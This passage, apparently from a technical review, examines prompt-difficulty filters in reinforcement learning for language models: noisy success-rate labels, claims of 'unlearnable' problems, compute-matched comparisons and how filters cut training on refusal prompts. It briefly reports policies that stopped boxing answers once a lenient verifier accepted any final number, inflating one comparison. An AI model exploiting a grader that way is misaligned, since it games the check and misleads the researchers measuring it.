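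| Band | Training prompts | Difficult prompts | Creative writing | Legal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| 10% to 30% | 3,500 | 69.9 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| 20% to 50% | 8,000 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| 40% to 60% | 7,600 | 70.3 | 37.1 | 42.9 |

All three bands improved on the starting model. The 10% to 30% band did worst on Arena-Hard, but it also had less than half as many prompts, so its weaker results may be due to its smaller training set rather than the difficulty of the prompts.

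In an earlier experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the filter. The score on difficult prompts fell from 76.5 to 69.7, below the model's score of 71.0 before reinforcement learning. The creative writing score fell from 58.9 to 56.1. They conclude that having a filter matters much more than its exact limits.

The evidence supports this for difficult prompts, where removing the filter lowered scores by 6.8 points and the three bands differed by only 1.3. It doesn't support this for creative writing, where removing the filter lowered scores by 2.8 points and the bands differed by 4.4. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different judges and their scores aren't on the same scale.

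Success-rate bands may also suit rubrics less well than pass/fail answers. Suppose every response to a prompt meets the same two of five criteria. The pass rate is 40%, in the middle of QUBRIC's band, but all the responses get the same reward, so GRPO gets no learning signal. Even if the responses meet different criteria, their rewards can still be equal when the criteria have equal weights. For graded rewards like these, a filter should check that total rewards differ within a group, as well as checking the average.

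## How many responses it takes to measure a prompt's difficulty

Developers can only estimate a prompt's success rate from a few passes and fails, although filters treat it as a known number. If a policy with success rate $p$ answers a prompt $N$ times, the number of passes follows the binomial distribution. The measured rate is correct on average, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For a prompt the policy solves half the time, the standard error is 18 percentage points with eight responses and 4 with 128.

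### "Unsolvable" often means "not yet solved"

All $N$ responses fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The last column of the table shows the success rate $p$ at which this happens 5% of the time.

| Responses | No pass if $p=0.10$ | No pass if $p=0.02$ | Rate at which 5% of measurements show no pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 85% | 31% |
| 16 | 19% | 72% | 17% |
| 32 | 3% | 52% | 9% |
| 128 | under 0.001% | 8% | 2% |

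Eight failures in a row therefore rule out only success rates above about 31%, at 95% confidence. Even so, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines a hard problem as one with no pass in eight attempts. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) go further and remove problems the policy never solves during screening, which they call intractable.

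Some of those problems would have been useful. A prompt with a 10% success rate has a 43% chance of producing no passes in a screening of eight responses. If it stayed in the pool, it would produce both passes and failures in 57% of groups of eight.

Even 128 failures don't prove that a problem is unsolvable. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes a test set of problems that a model answered incorrectly in all 128 attempts. In 128 fresh attempts at each problem, the same model gave at least one correct answer to about 19.5% of the problems.

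### Why prompts near a cut-off change sides

Suppose a filter keeps prompts with a measured success rate between 20% and 80%. With eight responses per prompt, it keeps those with two to six successes. A prompt with a true success rate of 25% should be kept, but the filter keeps it only 63% of the time. If a developer measures that prompt twice with the same policy, the two decisions differ 46% of the time, compared with 13% for a prompt with a true rate of 50%.

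Sampling more responses reduces the number of prompts whose difficulty label is uncertain, but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose a developer labels a prompt "hard" if at most 10% of its responses pass. A prompt with a true pass rate of 5% gets this label 66% of the time with eight responses and 99% of the time with 128. For a prompt with a true pass rate of exactly 10%, the figures are 43% and 48%, so its label is close to random in both cases.

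### The claim that some prompts are unlearnable

These errors matter most when researchers draw conclusions about a group of prompts defined by a cut-off. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) reports that many hard maths problems stay hard throughout training even though the policy sometimes solves them. The paper defines a problem as hard if its initial success rate is below 10%. A hard problem is "unlearnable" if it earns a reward at least once during training but its final success rate, measured with 32 responses, is still below 10%.

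They trained each of three small models three times and kept only the problems that got the same label in every run. They excluded any problem on which a model earned no reward in at least one run. The last column below is derived from their figures.

| Model | Unlearnable in every run | Learnable in every run | No reward in at least one run | Label changed between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% | 20.7% |
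| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.9% | 31.6% | 37.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 14.2% | 47.2% | 21.9% |

Chen and colleagues tested whether the unlearnable problems were unlearnable only because they had too few correct responses. They gave every problem one correct and seven incorrect responses per group, reusing old correct responses where necessary, but the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems remained. Removing the KL penalty or loosening the limit on how much one update can change the model didn't close the gap either.

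Chen and colleagues then compared the gradients of correct responses to different problems. Gradients for unlearnable problems had little in common with the rest, which suggests that training on other problems helps less with these. The correct answers to these problems also often came from bad reasoning. In one case, the model reached the right volume by multiplying the area of a square by a meaningless factor of one eighth. They conclude that the model represents these problems poorly and that reinforcement learning can't easily fix this. They acknowledge that their definition is an operational tool and that some problems will always fall near its boundary.

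### Measuring the same prompts again

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,023 problems from MATH, using five random seeds and eight responses per prompt. They then sampled 128 responses to each problem from one fixed version of the model. On 292 problems, at most 10% of the responses passed. The number of these that count as unlearnable depends on which ones a rule excludes:

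| Problems excluded from the 292 | Problems left |
|---|---|
| No reward in at least one of the five runs (Chen and colleagues' rule) | 74 |
| No reward in one particular run | 145 to 150 |
| No pass in the 128 responses | 181 |
| No reward in any of the five runs | 228 |

The paper's main text describes the 181 problems as those with no pass, but its appendix and other figures show that they are the ones with at least one.

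The total differs by at most five problems between seeds, but changing how the seeds are combined moves it from 74 to 228. A problem with an 80% chance of earning a reward in any one run earns one in all five runs only 33% of the time, but in at least one run more than 99.9% of the time. Adding runs therefore keeps shrinking Chen and colleagues' set instead of bringing it closer to the set of problems with a true success rate below 10%.

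Their rule excluded 218 of the 292 problems, but the model solved 116 of those at least once in the 128 later responses. The totals imply that 154 of the 218 had earned a reward in at least one training run. At least 38 problems earned a reward during training but were never solved in the 128 responses, so neither measurement identifies the problems that the model can't solve.

To separate the effect of training from the effect of sampling, Chakma and colleagues used one unchanged model to measure the problems' difficulty twice. They compared the two resulting sets of hard problems by Jaccard similarity, the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either. With 32 responses per problem, the similarity was 0.798, compared with 0.751 for models trained with different seeds. Sampling alone therefore reproduced about 81% of the disagreement that seemed to come from training.

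### The number of responses needed for a stable label

The agreement between two measurements depends on how many prompts lie near the cut-off. Let $\tau$ be the cut-off and $q_N(p)$ the probability that a prompt with success rate $p$ gets the label "hard", meaning that it has at most $\lfloor\tau N\rfloor$ passes in $N$ responses. It gets the label in both measurements with probability $q_N(p)^2$ and in at least one with probability $2q_N(p)-q_N(p)^2$. Averaging over the success rates in the pool gives the predicted similarity:

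$$J_N=\frac{\mathbb E\big[q_N(p)^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[2q_N(p)-q_N(p)^2\big]}.$$

Chakma and colleagues estimated the distribution of true success rates from their 128 responses per problem, correcting for sampling noise. With a cut-off of 10%, the formula gave these results:

| Responses per prompt | Predicted similarity |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | about 0.80 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
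| 2,111 | 0.95 |

If the two sets are the same size, a similarity of 0.63 means they share about 77% of their problems. The last two rows extrapolate beyond the data. To test the method, Chakma and colleagues fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 responses before sampling new responses. They predicted agreement of 0.813 and 0.840 and measured 0.845 and 0.874, so the formula's predictions were slightly low. The numbers of responses required will be different for another model, pool or cut-off.

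More responses can make the labels less stable. The predicted similarity is 0.742 with 10 responses but 0.723 with 19. A 10% cut-off allows one pass in both cases, but one pass is only 5.3% of 19 responses, so the effective cut-off is stricter with 19. A developer using a 10% cut-off should therefore use a multiple of ten responses.

How the developer combines the responses also matters. Chakma and colleagues compared one measurement of 128 responses with four measurements of 32, where a problem counted as hard only if all four agreed. Repeating the single measurement gave a similarity of 0.877, compared with 0.791 for the set of four. For a problem with a true success rate of 6%, the measurement of 128 gives a hard label about 95% of the time. A single measurement of 32 does so 88% of the time, but all four do so only 59% of the time.

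Developers should therefore pool all responses from the same policy before applying the cut-off. If a prompt is still close to the cut-off, Chakma and colleagues recommend reporting the probability that the prompt belongs to the set instead of a yes or no.

### What survives of the unlearnability claim

Models do improve more slowly on the problems labeled "unlearnable". Chakma and colleagues tracked Chen and colleagues' published groups of problems through new training runs. Over 100 training steps, the average reward rose by 0.042 for the "unlearnable" group, 0.112 for the learnable group and 0.380 for the easy group. The gain for the "unlearnable" group was a little over a third of the gain for the learnable group. Since the labels came from earlier runs, chance results in the new runs can't have created the difference.

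The evidence from gradients is weaker than it looked, because noise makes gradients look less alike and an average of fewer gradients is noisier. In a sample of 200 responses per problem, the median unlearnable problem had eight correct responses, while the median easy one had 65. If every problem had the same true gradient, with length 1, and each response added noise with a squared length of 8, the similarity between two problems would be about 0.5 with eight correct responses each and 0.89 with 65.

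Before Chakma and colleagues corrected for the number of correct responses, easy problems had 2.33 times the gradient similarity of unlearnable ones. When they used 11 correct responses for every problem, the ratio fell to 1.54 (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.88). Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had enough correct responses for this test, and these were probably the easier ones. The cause of the remaining difference between easy and unlearnable problems is unknown.

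The replication also differed from the original in 17 of 47 settings. Most importantly, it limited responses to 1,024 tokens instead of 5,120, which cuts off more answers to hard problems. When Chakma and colleagues measured the finished model again with the longer limit, the set of hard problems changed no more than it did when they repeated the measurement with the same limit, but they didn't repeat the training with the longer limit.

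Unstable labels may still be good enough for a training filter. Chakma and colleagues trained models with two versions of the exclusion rule, one that removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and one that removed 27.6%. The models' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, although the experiment was too small to detect differences of that size reliably. A filter can be wrong about some prompts and still improve the pool on average, but a claim that a particular prompt is unlearnable depends on that prompt's label being correct.

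### Cheaper substitutes

Fixed difficulty labels require no sampling, and on average they predict accuracy fairly well. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), the average accuracy of three small models falls from 67.1% on the easiest of MATH's five levels to 17.9% on the hardest. But accuracy varies almost as much by subject, from 60.4% in prealgebra to 15.7% in precalculus, so the level alone is a rough guide to the difficulty of a single problem.

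People and models also find different problems hard. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, compared human difficulty ratings with the share of eight language models that got each problem wrong. The rank correlation was 0.354 on one set of 500 maths problems and 0.535 on another. Eight right-or-wrong answers per problem are a noisy measure of difficulty, so the true correlations are probably higher. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had missed.

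The length of a model's own solution can be as informative as a human rating. Bao and colleagues found that solution length had rank correlations of 0.573 and 0.489 with the other models' error rate on the same two sets. But that error rate measures how hard a problem is for models in general, and a developer needs to know how hard it is for one particular policy.

A weaker model's success rate is most useful for finding easy prompts, because a stronger policy will probably solve any problem that the weaker model nearly always solves. The weaker model's failures are much less informative about how the policy will perform. Fang and colleagues therefore used a weak model only to remove easy problems, then measured the difficulty of the rest with the policy.

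Other methods need neither answers nor a verifier. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, present a selector called LIFT:

1. The policy writes the first few hundred tokens of one answer, always choosing the most probable next token.
2. The same policy computes the probability of each token with the question in its input and with the question removed.
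3. LIFT adds up the logarithms of the ratios between these probabilities and selects the prompts with the highest totals.

A token whose probability is 0.5 with the question and 0.001 without it adds 6.2 to the score. The score is meant to measure how much the question shapes the reasoning, but a long question may also score highly because the answer repeats its names and numbers.

Jiang and colleagues found that, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the score had a rank correlation of 0.41 with prompt length. High-scoring prompts were slightly harder, with a correlation of −0.22 that shrank only to −0.18 after controlling for length. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the correlation with length was 0.77, and the link with difficulty disappeared after controlling for length. The prompts selected for that model averaged 262 tokens, compared with 99 for the whole pool.

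Two of the selected prompts are near the top of their model's ranking, but only one is hard for the model that selected it. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B never solved its prompt, a 207-token question about income tax, in 16 attempts. The DeepSeek model solved its prompt, a 211-token story about a tourist who loses her camera, in seven of 16 attempts.

Across six comparisons, policies trained on prompts selected by LIFT scored an average of 0.4 points higher than those trained on random prompts, with results ranging from 0.7 points lower to 1.3 points higher. Some of that small gain may come from LIFT choosing longer questions. Comparing LIFT with random prompts of the same length would test this.

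*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that mean reward-model scores from 10 and 20 responses are distributed almost identically. Even with low sampling noise, though, these scores may not be a valid measure of difficulty, because they can reflect the type of prompt instead.

### Difficulty changes with the policy

A success rate depends on the response length limit as well as the prompt and the policy. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) points out that an answer cut off at the limit counts as a failure even if the policy could have finished it. In one of the paper's experiments, replacing GPT-5-nano with gpt-oss-120b moved 32.3% of 15,470 problems between three groups: never solved, sometimes solved and always solved. With only eight responses per problem, some of these problems would have moved even if the same model had produced both sets of responses.

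Training changes the policy, so even a very accurate measurement soon goes out of date. At a success rate of 10%, the standard error is 7.5 points with 16 responses and 1.9 points with 242. In Chakma and colleagues' runs, the success rate on learnable problems rose 1.9 points in about 17 training steps on average. For problems like these, the extra precision of 242 responses doesn't last long, so smaller and more frequent measurements make more sense during training.

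However, frequent measurement takes a lot of compute. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (2026) compares several ways of tracking difficulty over three passes through 150,000 prompts. Repeated sampling from the current policy was the most accurate but added about 45 to 48 hours of computation, while estimates made once before training quickly became outdated. Predictors that learn from the training responses avoid most of this computation. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) reports rank correlations above 0.5 between MoPPS's predictions and measured success rates.

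## How much compute and data selection saves

Whether prompt selection saves anything depends on how savings are measured. Bae and colleagues' narrow filter overtook plain GRPO in less than half as many updates, but each update required many more responses.

### What a comparison holds equal

Suppose plain GRPO generates eight groups per update, and half of them provide no learning signal because all their responses get the same reward. A filter that discards these groups has to generate 16 to fill a batch of eight. Each update then uses eight groups with mixed rewards instead of four, so assume it raises accuracy by 0.15 points, compared with 0.10 for plain GRPO. If generating eight groups takes 40 seconds and updating the model takes 60, a full step takes 100 seconds with plain GRPO and 140 with the filter.

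| Held equal | Updates, plain GRPO | Updates, filter | Gain, plain GRPO | Gain, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 100 | 100 | 10 points | 15 points |
| Generated responses | 200 | 100 | 20 points | 15 points |
| Training time | 140 | 100 | 14 points | 15 points |

The filter is much more efficient than plain GRPO per update and slightly more efficient per GPU-hour, but less efficient per response. If updating the model took 20 seconds instead of 60, plain GRPO would also be more efficient per GPU-hour.

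Counting updates leaves out generation, and counting generated tokens leaves out the time spent updating the model and reading candidate prompts. GPU-hours cover all of this but depend on the hardware and software. Developers who pay people for preference labels may care most about the number of labels, and may accept a selector as slow as the one Oh and colleagues tested.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger reversal in real training runs. It tested a reward that scores the intermediate steps of a solution by sampling four continuations from each of five points in it. The continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. For the same number of tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 50 updates with this reward and 584 with plain GRPO. The step-by-step reward led by 1.5 points after equal numbers of updates, but trailed by 14.3 points at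 equal tokens and 7.8 at equal training time. The gap is smaller for time because software can generate many continuations in parallel, and the model never trains on them.

### A preregistered test at equal compute

Singh and colleagues then applied the same accounting to prompt selection. They trained six small Qwen and Llama models on MATH problems with numeric answers. Each model had a fixed budget of 8 to 22 million generated tokens, including those in discarded groups. The researchers preregistered the studies by writing down their hypotheses and main comparisons before the main runs. They kept these plans in the project's own files, not in a public registry, so the evidence for the plans' dates is the file records.

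Their selector, the critic filter, adds little to a normal GRPO step:

1. Draw 24 candidate prompts from the pool.
2. Pass each prompt through the policy without generating an answer, and predict the success rate from the policy's internal state at the end of the prompt.
3. Keep the six prompts with predictions closest to 50%, plus two others at random.
4. Sample eight responses to each of these eight prompts, and update the policy.
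5. Refit the predictor on the results of the last 32 steps.

The table shows the difference in accuracy between GRPO with the filter and plain GRPO at the same number of tokens, on a pool of problems from levels 3 to 5 of MATH. The two runs in each pair used the same random seed, so they drew prompts from the same sequence.

| Model | Pairs of runs | Average predicted success of candidates | Filter minus plain GRPO (95% interval) |
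|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54 | 42% | +1.7 points (1.2 to 2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 40% | +0.8 (0.4 to 1.1) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24 | 42% | +0.4 (−0.1 to 1.0) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24 | 59% | +0.2 (−0.6 to 1.1) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24 | 68% | −0.4 (−1.0 to 0.2) |
| Qwen3-4B | 12 | 70% | −0.2 (−1.5 to 1.0) |

Only the first two gains are statistically significant, and both are small compared with the effect of training itself. Plain GRPO raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy by about 10 points and Qwen2.5-1.5B's by about 20. The gains also held on 1,543 previously unused MATH problems (1.1 and 0.8 points) and on grade-school maths problems that neither method trained on (1.3 and 1.1 points).

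Scoring candidates made runs with the filter 9% to 14% longer for these two models. At equal training time, the filter's lead falls to 1.0 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.5 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Singh and colleagues label these time comparisons exploratory because they didn't plan them in advance. In the latest 24 pairs of runs on Qwen3-0.6B, the lead at equal time was 0.4 points, and its interval included zero.

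Detecting effects this small requires many runs. Given the spread between pairs on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an experiment with three pairs would have an uncertainty of about ±3.3 points, four times the gain. Six pairs on Qwen3-1.7B gave a significant lead of 1.0 points, but the lead disappeared in 18 new pairs. Many comparisons between selectors in other papers use three or four runs, or only one.

#### The control with random candidates

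Because the filter draws 24 prompts and trains on eight, it moves through the pool three times as fast as plain GRPO. This alone could help, for instance by bringing in new prompts sooner. To check, Singh and colleagues ran a control that drew the same 24 candidates and chose eight at random.

The control scored 1.7 points lower than the filter on Qwen3-0.6B. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it scored 1.0 points lower in one study and 0.9 points lower in another with new seeds. The choice of prompts therefore accounts for most or all of the gain. On Qwen3-0.6B, the control was 0.8 points above plain GRPO, with an interval from −0.3 to 1.9, so the faster pass through the pool may have contributed a little there.

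#### Other ways to select

Dynamic sampling scored 1.8 points lower than plain GRPO when both used the same number of tokens, because the groups it discards count towards the token budget. This comparison was not one of the study's main tests. It used 12 pairs of runs on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with a smaller pool of harder problems. The critic filter gained 2.3 points in the same setting. Dynamic sampling may lose less at equal training time, since generating a response takes less time than training on it.

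A simpler filter used only the result of each prompt's most recent group, with no predictor and no extra pass through the policy. It gained 0.6 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and its final accuracy was not significantly different from the critic filter's. The predictor mainly helped early in training, before most prompts had a past result. Filtering by MATH's published difficulty levels gained almost nothing.

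### When selection helps

The critic filter raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting at the standard learning rate. Having fewer silent groups is the usual argument for choosing prompts with success rates near 50%, but the largest increase in mixed groups came with Qwen3-0.6B on easy problems, where the filter brought no gain.

Singh and colleagues also tried a filter that chose prompts with predicted success rates near 85%. The table compares it with the standard filter over 18 runs of Qwen3-0.6B on the main pool. The gain happened to be larger in these early runs than in later ones.

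| Prompts used for training | Final accuracy | Groups all wrong | Groups all correct | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 44.0% | 36% | 14% | 50% |
| Random choice of candidates | 44.7% | 35% | 14% | 50% |
| Predicted success near 50% | 46.4% | 24% | 15% | 61% |
| Predicted success near 85% | 46.4% | 15% | 34% | 51% |

The 85% filter had almost as many silent groups as plain GRPO but gained as much as the 50% filter. The formula $U(p)$ counts only the chance of a mixed group, so it can't explain this result. But both filters moved training towards easier prompts and away from those the policy always failed.

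This led Singh and colleagues to propose instead that selection helps when the model is more likely to fail than to succeed on the candidate prompts. Choosing the prompts nearest 50% makes the training set easier if the average predicted success is 40%, but harder if it is 70%. They proposed this after seeing the results in five settings, so they tested it with six new predictions.

| Test | Average predicted success | Prediction | Result | Held? |
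|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B on the hardest problems | 39% | Gain | +1.1 points | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B on easy problems | 79% | No gain | −0.5 | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% | No gain | −0.4 | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42% | Gain | +0.4, not significant | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B, filter aimed at 25% | 42% | Gain disappears | 2.8 below the 50% filter | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, filter aimed at 25% | 40% | Gain disappears | 1.0 below the 50% filter | Yes |

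Getting five of six predictions right is less impressive than it sounds, because most settings show no gain, which makes predicting none fairly safe, and only one of the two predicted gains appeared. The failed prediction was close, as the filter led on Llama-3.2-1B at every check after the start of training, but there is still no significant final gain outside the Qwen family.

The two tests with the filter aimed at 25% are the most convincing because each kept the model and the pool the same and changed only which candidates the filter selected. Choosing harder prompts removed the gain on both models.

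Moving training towards easier prompts doesn't always improve results. With Qwen3-1.7B on the main pool, the 85% filter cut the share of groups with only wrong answers from 25% to 10% but brought no gain. This fits the rule, since the candidates already had an average predicted success of 59%, but the experiments don't explain why easier prompts help some models and not others.

Using the rule takes some compute. Singh and colleagues say a short pilot run with plain GRPO is enough, because its average training reward separates most of the settings in the same way. But Llama-3.2-3B solved only 38% of its attempts in the first three steps and 70% over the whole run, so a very short pilot would have wrongly suggested a gain. For Llama-3.2-1B, Singh and colleagues ran the pilots to the full token budget, which takes several times the compute that the filter could save in one run.

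### What the lead is worth

The filter's main effect is faster early progress. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, its lead peaked at 2.6 points after three sixteenths of the budget and then shrank to 0.8. On the two models where the filter produced a gain on the main pool, it reached plain GRPO's final accuracy with 22% fewer tokens. Reaching that accuracy took 15% less training time on Qwen3-0.6B and 13% less on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A plain run on Qwen3-0.6B took about half an hour on one GPU, so the filter saved about five minutes there.

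Longer training removed most of the filter's lead. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B for twice the normal budget in 24 pairs of runs. The filter was ahead by 1.9 points at the normal budget but by only 0.5 points at twice that budget, with an interval from −0.5 to 1.6.

In an earlier version of this test, the filter was still 2.1 points ahead at twice the budget. But when a policy didn't box its answer, the verifier accepted the last number in the response as the answer, and some policies stopped boxing their answers. This happened more often with plain GRPO, which may have inflated the filter's lead. The later runs used a verifier that accepts only boxed answers.

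A better learning rate can help plain GRPO about as much as the filter does. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the rate raised plain GRPO's final accuracy by 1.9 points, matching the filter at the original rate. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, doubling the rate lowered both methods' final accuracy by about three points, but starting at the doubled rate and lowering it steadily to zero worked better. With this schedule, plain GRPO finished 0.5 points below the filter at the original rate, which was not a significant difference. When both methods used the schedule, the filter led by only 0.2 points.

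The filter and the learning rate are therefore partly substitutes. A poorly tuned baseline seriously weakens any claim about selection, because the selector may only be making up for a learning rate that is too low. Selection can still be useful, since a developer may need several runs to find a good learning rate, and a change that helps one model can harm another. The researchers also didn't tune any of these schedules for the filter.

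### Small subsets of prompts

Other researchers claim much larger savings, but they count prompts instead of compute. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, selected 1,389 of 8,523 MATH problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Their score compares each prompt's reward over the course of training with the average for the whole pool. If $r_i^k$ is the reward of prompt $i$ in pass $k$ through the pool and $\bar r^k$ is the average reward in that pass, the score is

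$$s_i=1-\frac{\sum_k (r_i^k-\bar r^k)^2}{\sum_k (1-\bar r^k)^2}.$$

A prompt whose reward follows the average exactly scores 1. A prompt that the policy always solves has a reward of 1 in every pass, so it scores 0. Li and colleagues kept the prompts that scored above 0.6.

| Training prompts | Average on three maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.5% |
| 1,389 at random | 49.4% |
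| 1,389 selected | 58.1% |
| All 8,523 | 57.0% |

The selected prompts beat random ones by almost nine points. That gap is too large to dismiss as noise from the benchmarks' small test sets, although Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs. They suggest that such selection could greatly reduce training compute. But calculating the score requires the results of training on all 8,523 prompts, so a developer has to do the full run first. If a run on the subset took a sixth of the compute of a full run, the method would save compute overall by the second run on the subset, but it never would if both runs took the same number of steps. Li and colleagues report no totals for tokens or GPU-hours.

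#### Training on one example

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single maths problem and raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a pool of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same MATH500 accuracy. Average accuracy across six maths benchmarks was 35.7% with the single problem and 35.9% with the full pool.

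Training on one problem reduced the number of prompts but not the compute. Wang and colleagues copied the problem 128 times to fill each batch and sampled eight responses to each copy, so they generated 1,024 responses per step, as with the full pool. Over 2,000 steps, that is about two million attempts at one problem. They had also chosen the problem from a ranking that took 500 steps of training on all 1,209 problems. The ranking used the answers to every problem, so the method didn't save the work of writing an answer key either.

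The ranking favoured problems whose success rate varied most during training, but a problem's rank hardly mattered. The best single problem to train on ranked thirteenth, and almost every problem tested raised the MATH500 score by at least 30 points, including some near the bottom of the ranking. The exceptions were two problems that the policy could rarely solve. The top-ranked problem, about wind pressure on a sail, even had a slightly wrong reference answer, 12.8 instead of 12.7. Before training, the policy gave 12.7 in 58% of its attempts and 12.8 in only 6%.

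If training on nearly any problem works, even one with a wrong answer, the model is probably not learning much maths from it. Wang and colleagues found that a large part of the improvement came from fixing the format of the model's answers, both when training on one problem and when training on the full pool. Training with no reward, only a loss term that encourages varied responses, raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points, nearly three quarters of the gain from training on one problem.

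#### Dependence on the base model

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested whether results like these hold for other models and tasks. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths and logic puzzles. They measured how well a model could already do a task by pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Training on one example generally helped with the task it came from. But where the base model was weak, it learned little from minimal training, while ordinary reinforcement learning still worked.

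Their experiments with random rewards show how much a strong base model can gain from training that teaches it nothing specific:

| Model and task | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5% | 10.2% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |

Qwen2.5-7B's training data may have included some of the maths benchmarks. Given the first 60% of a problem from AMC, it completed the rest word for word 34% of the time, while Llama never did. Wu and colleagues argue that memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards also helped both models on a set of logic tasks that showed no sign of it.

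LIMR and most of Wang and colleagues' experiments used Qwen maths models. Wang and colleagues also report improvements with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so the effect isn't unique to Qwen, but it may not carry over to tasks that the base model does badly.

Small random subsets can also do nearly as well as the full pool with these models. Jiang and colleagues drew prompts at random from the 1,389 in LIMR's selection and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on them. With 28 prompts, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 19.9% to 39.2%, compared with 40.1% for all 1,389. Seven random prompts from another pool of 350 gave 36.7%, compared with 39.4% for the whole pool. Every run had 270 training steps, so using fewer prompts didn't shorten training.

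Given these results, matching the full pool is weak evidence that a selector works, because a few random prompts may do nearly as well. But Li and colleagues' random subset fell well short of their full pool, so random prompts aren't always enough. Subsets are most useful when each prompt is expensive to prepare, for example when an expert has to write tests for it. The selector then has to work without the answers, as Jiang and colleagues' method does.

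### Larger models, longer tasks and other rewards

Singh and colleagues' largest model had 4 billion parameters, and its responses were limited to 768 tokens. Their results could be better or worse at a larger scale. Stronger models solve more of the prompts in an ordinary pool, so by their rule, selecting prompts with success rates near 50% would help only if the pool were hard enough. Larger training runs also take longer, so a 15% reduction would save much more than five minutes.

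On long agent tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large codebase, predicting success would add a smaller share to the total compute, and discarding a finished group of attempts would waste more. One attempt can take thousands of tokens and many calls to outside tools, while reading the task description still takes one short pass. But difficulty may be much harder to predict from a bug report than from a maths problem, and none of these experiments tested whether a predictor would still work.

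The rule has no obvious equivalent for open-ended requests. Singh and colleagues used only pass/fail rewards, where a 50% pass rate has a clear meaning. A reward model's scores have no natural midpoint and leave few groups without a training signal, so any saving would have to come from something other than avoiding those groups and would need to be tested separately at equal compute.

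## What a model loses when solved prompts are dropped

Most prompt pools cover several tasks, so a rule that favours success rates near 50% also determines how much training each task gets. It cuts training most on tasks that the policy always fails or already does well, and the tasks it does well can include behaviour that the developer wants to preserve.

### A pool with three topics

Suppose a pool contains 5,000 maths problems with a success rate of 0.5, 3,000 coding problems with a success rate of 0.05, and 2,000 requests that the model should refuse and does refuse 99% of the time. The trainer samples eight responses to each prompt. The formula for $U(p)$ gives the expected number of mixed groups. The last two columns are for a narrower filter that keeps only groups in which 20% to 80% of responses pass (two to six out of eight).

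| Topic | Share of pool | Mixed groups | Share of mixed groups | Groups with 2 to 6 passes | Share of these groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 50% | 4,961 | 81% | 4,648 | 96.3% |
| Coding | 30% | 1,010 | 16% | 172 | 3.6% |
| Refusals | 20% | 155 | 3% | 5 | 0.1% |

Prompts that the policy should refuse make up a fifth of the pool but only about 3% of the groups that train it. The narrower filter removes almost all of these groups. A policy that refuses 99% of the time rarely gives two harmful answers in eight attempts, so its typical mixed group has seven refusals and one harmful answer. The narrower filter discards that group even though it contains the mistake that training should correct.

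### Discarding a group or removing a prompt

Discarding silent groups does not cause the drop from 20% to 3%. Without a KL penalty, a silent group contributes no gradient, so plain GRPO on the whole pool learns from the same 81/16/3 mixture. If the trainer averages the loss over all groups, discarding the silent ones makes the average gradient about 1.6 times as large in this pool without changing its expected direction.

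The discarded prompts also remain in the pool, so the signal for refusals grows when the policy starts to get them wrong. Suppose training on maths lowers the policy's success rate on refusal prompts from 99% to 80%. About 83% of the refusal groups are then mixed. If nothing else changes, each pass through the pool produces 1,664 mixed refusal groups, or 22% of all mixed groups.

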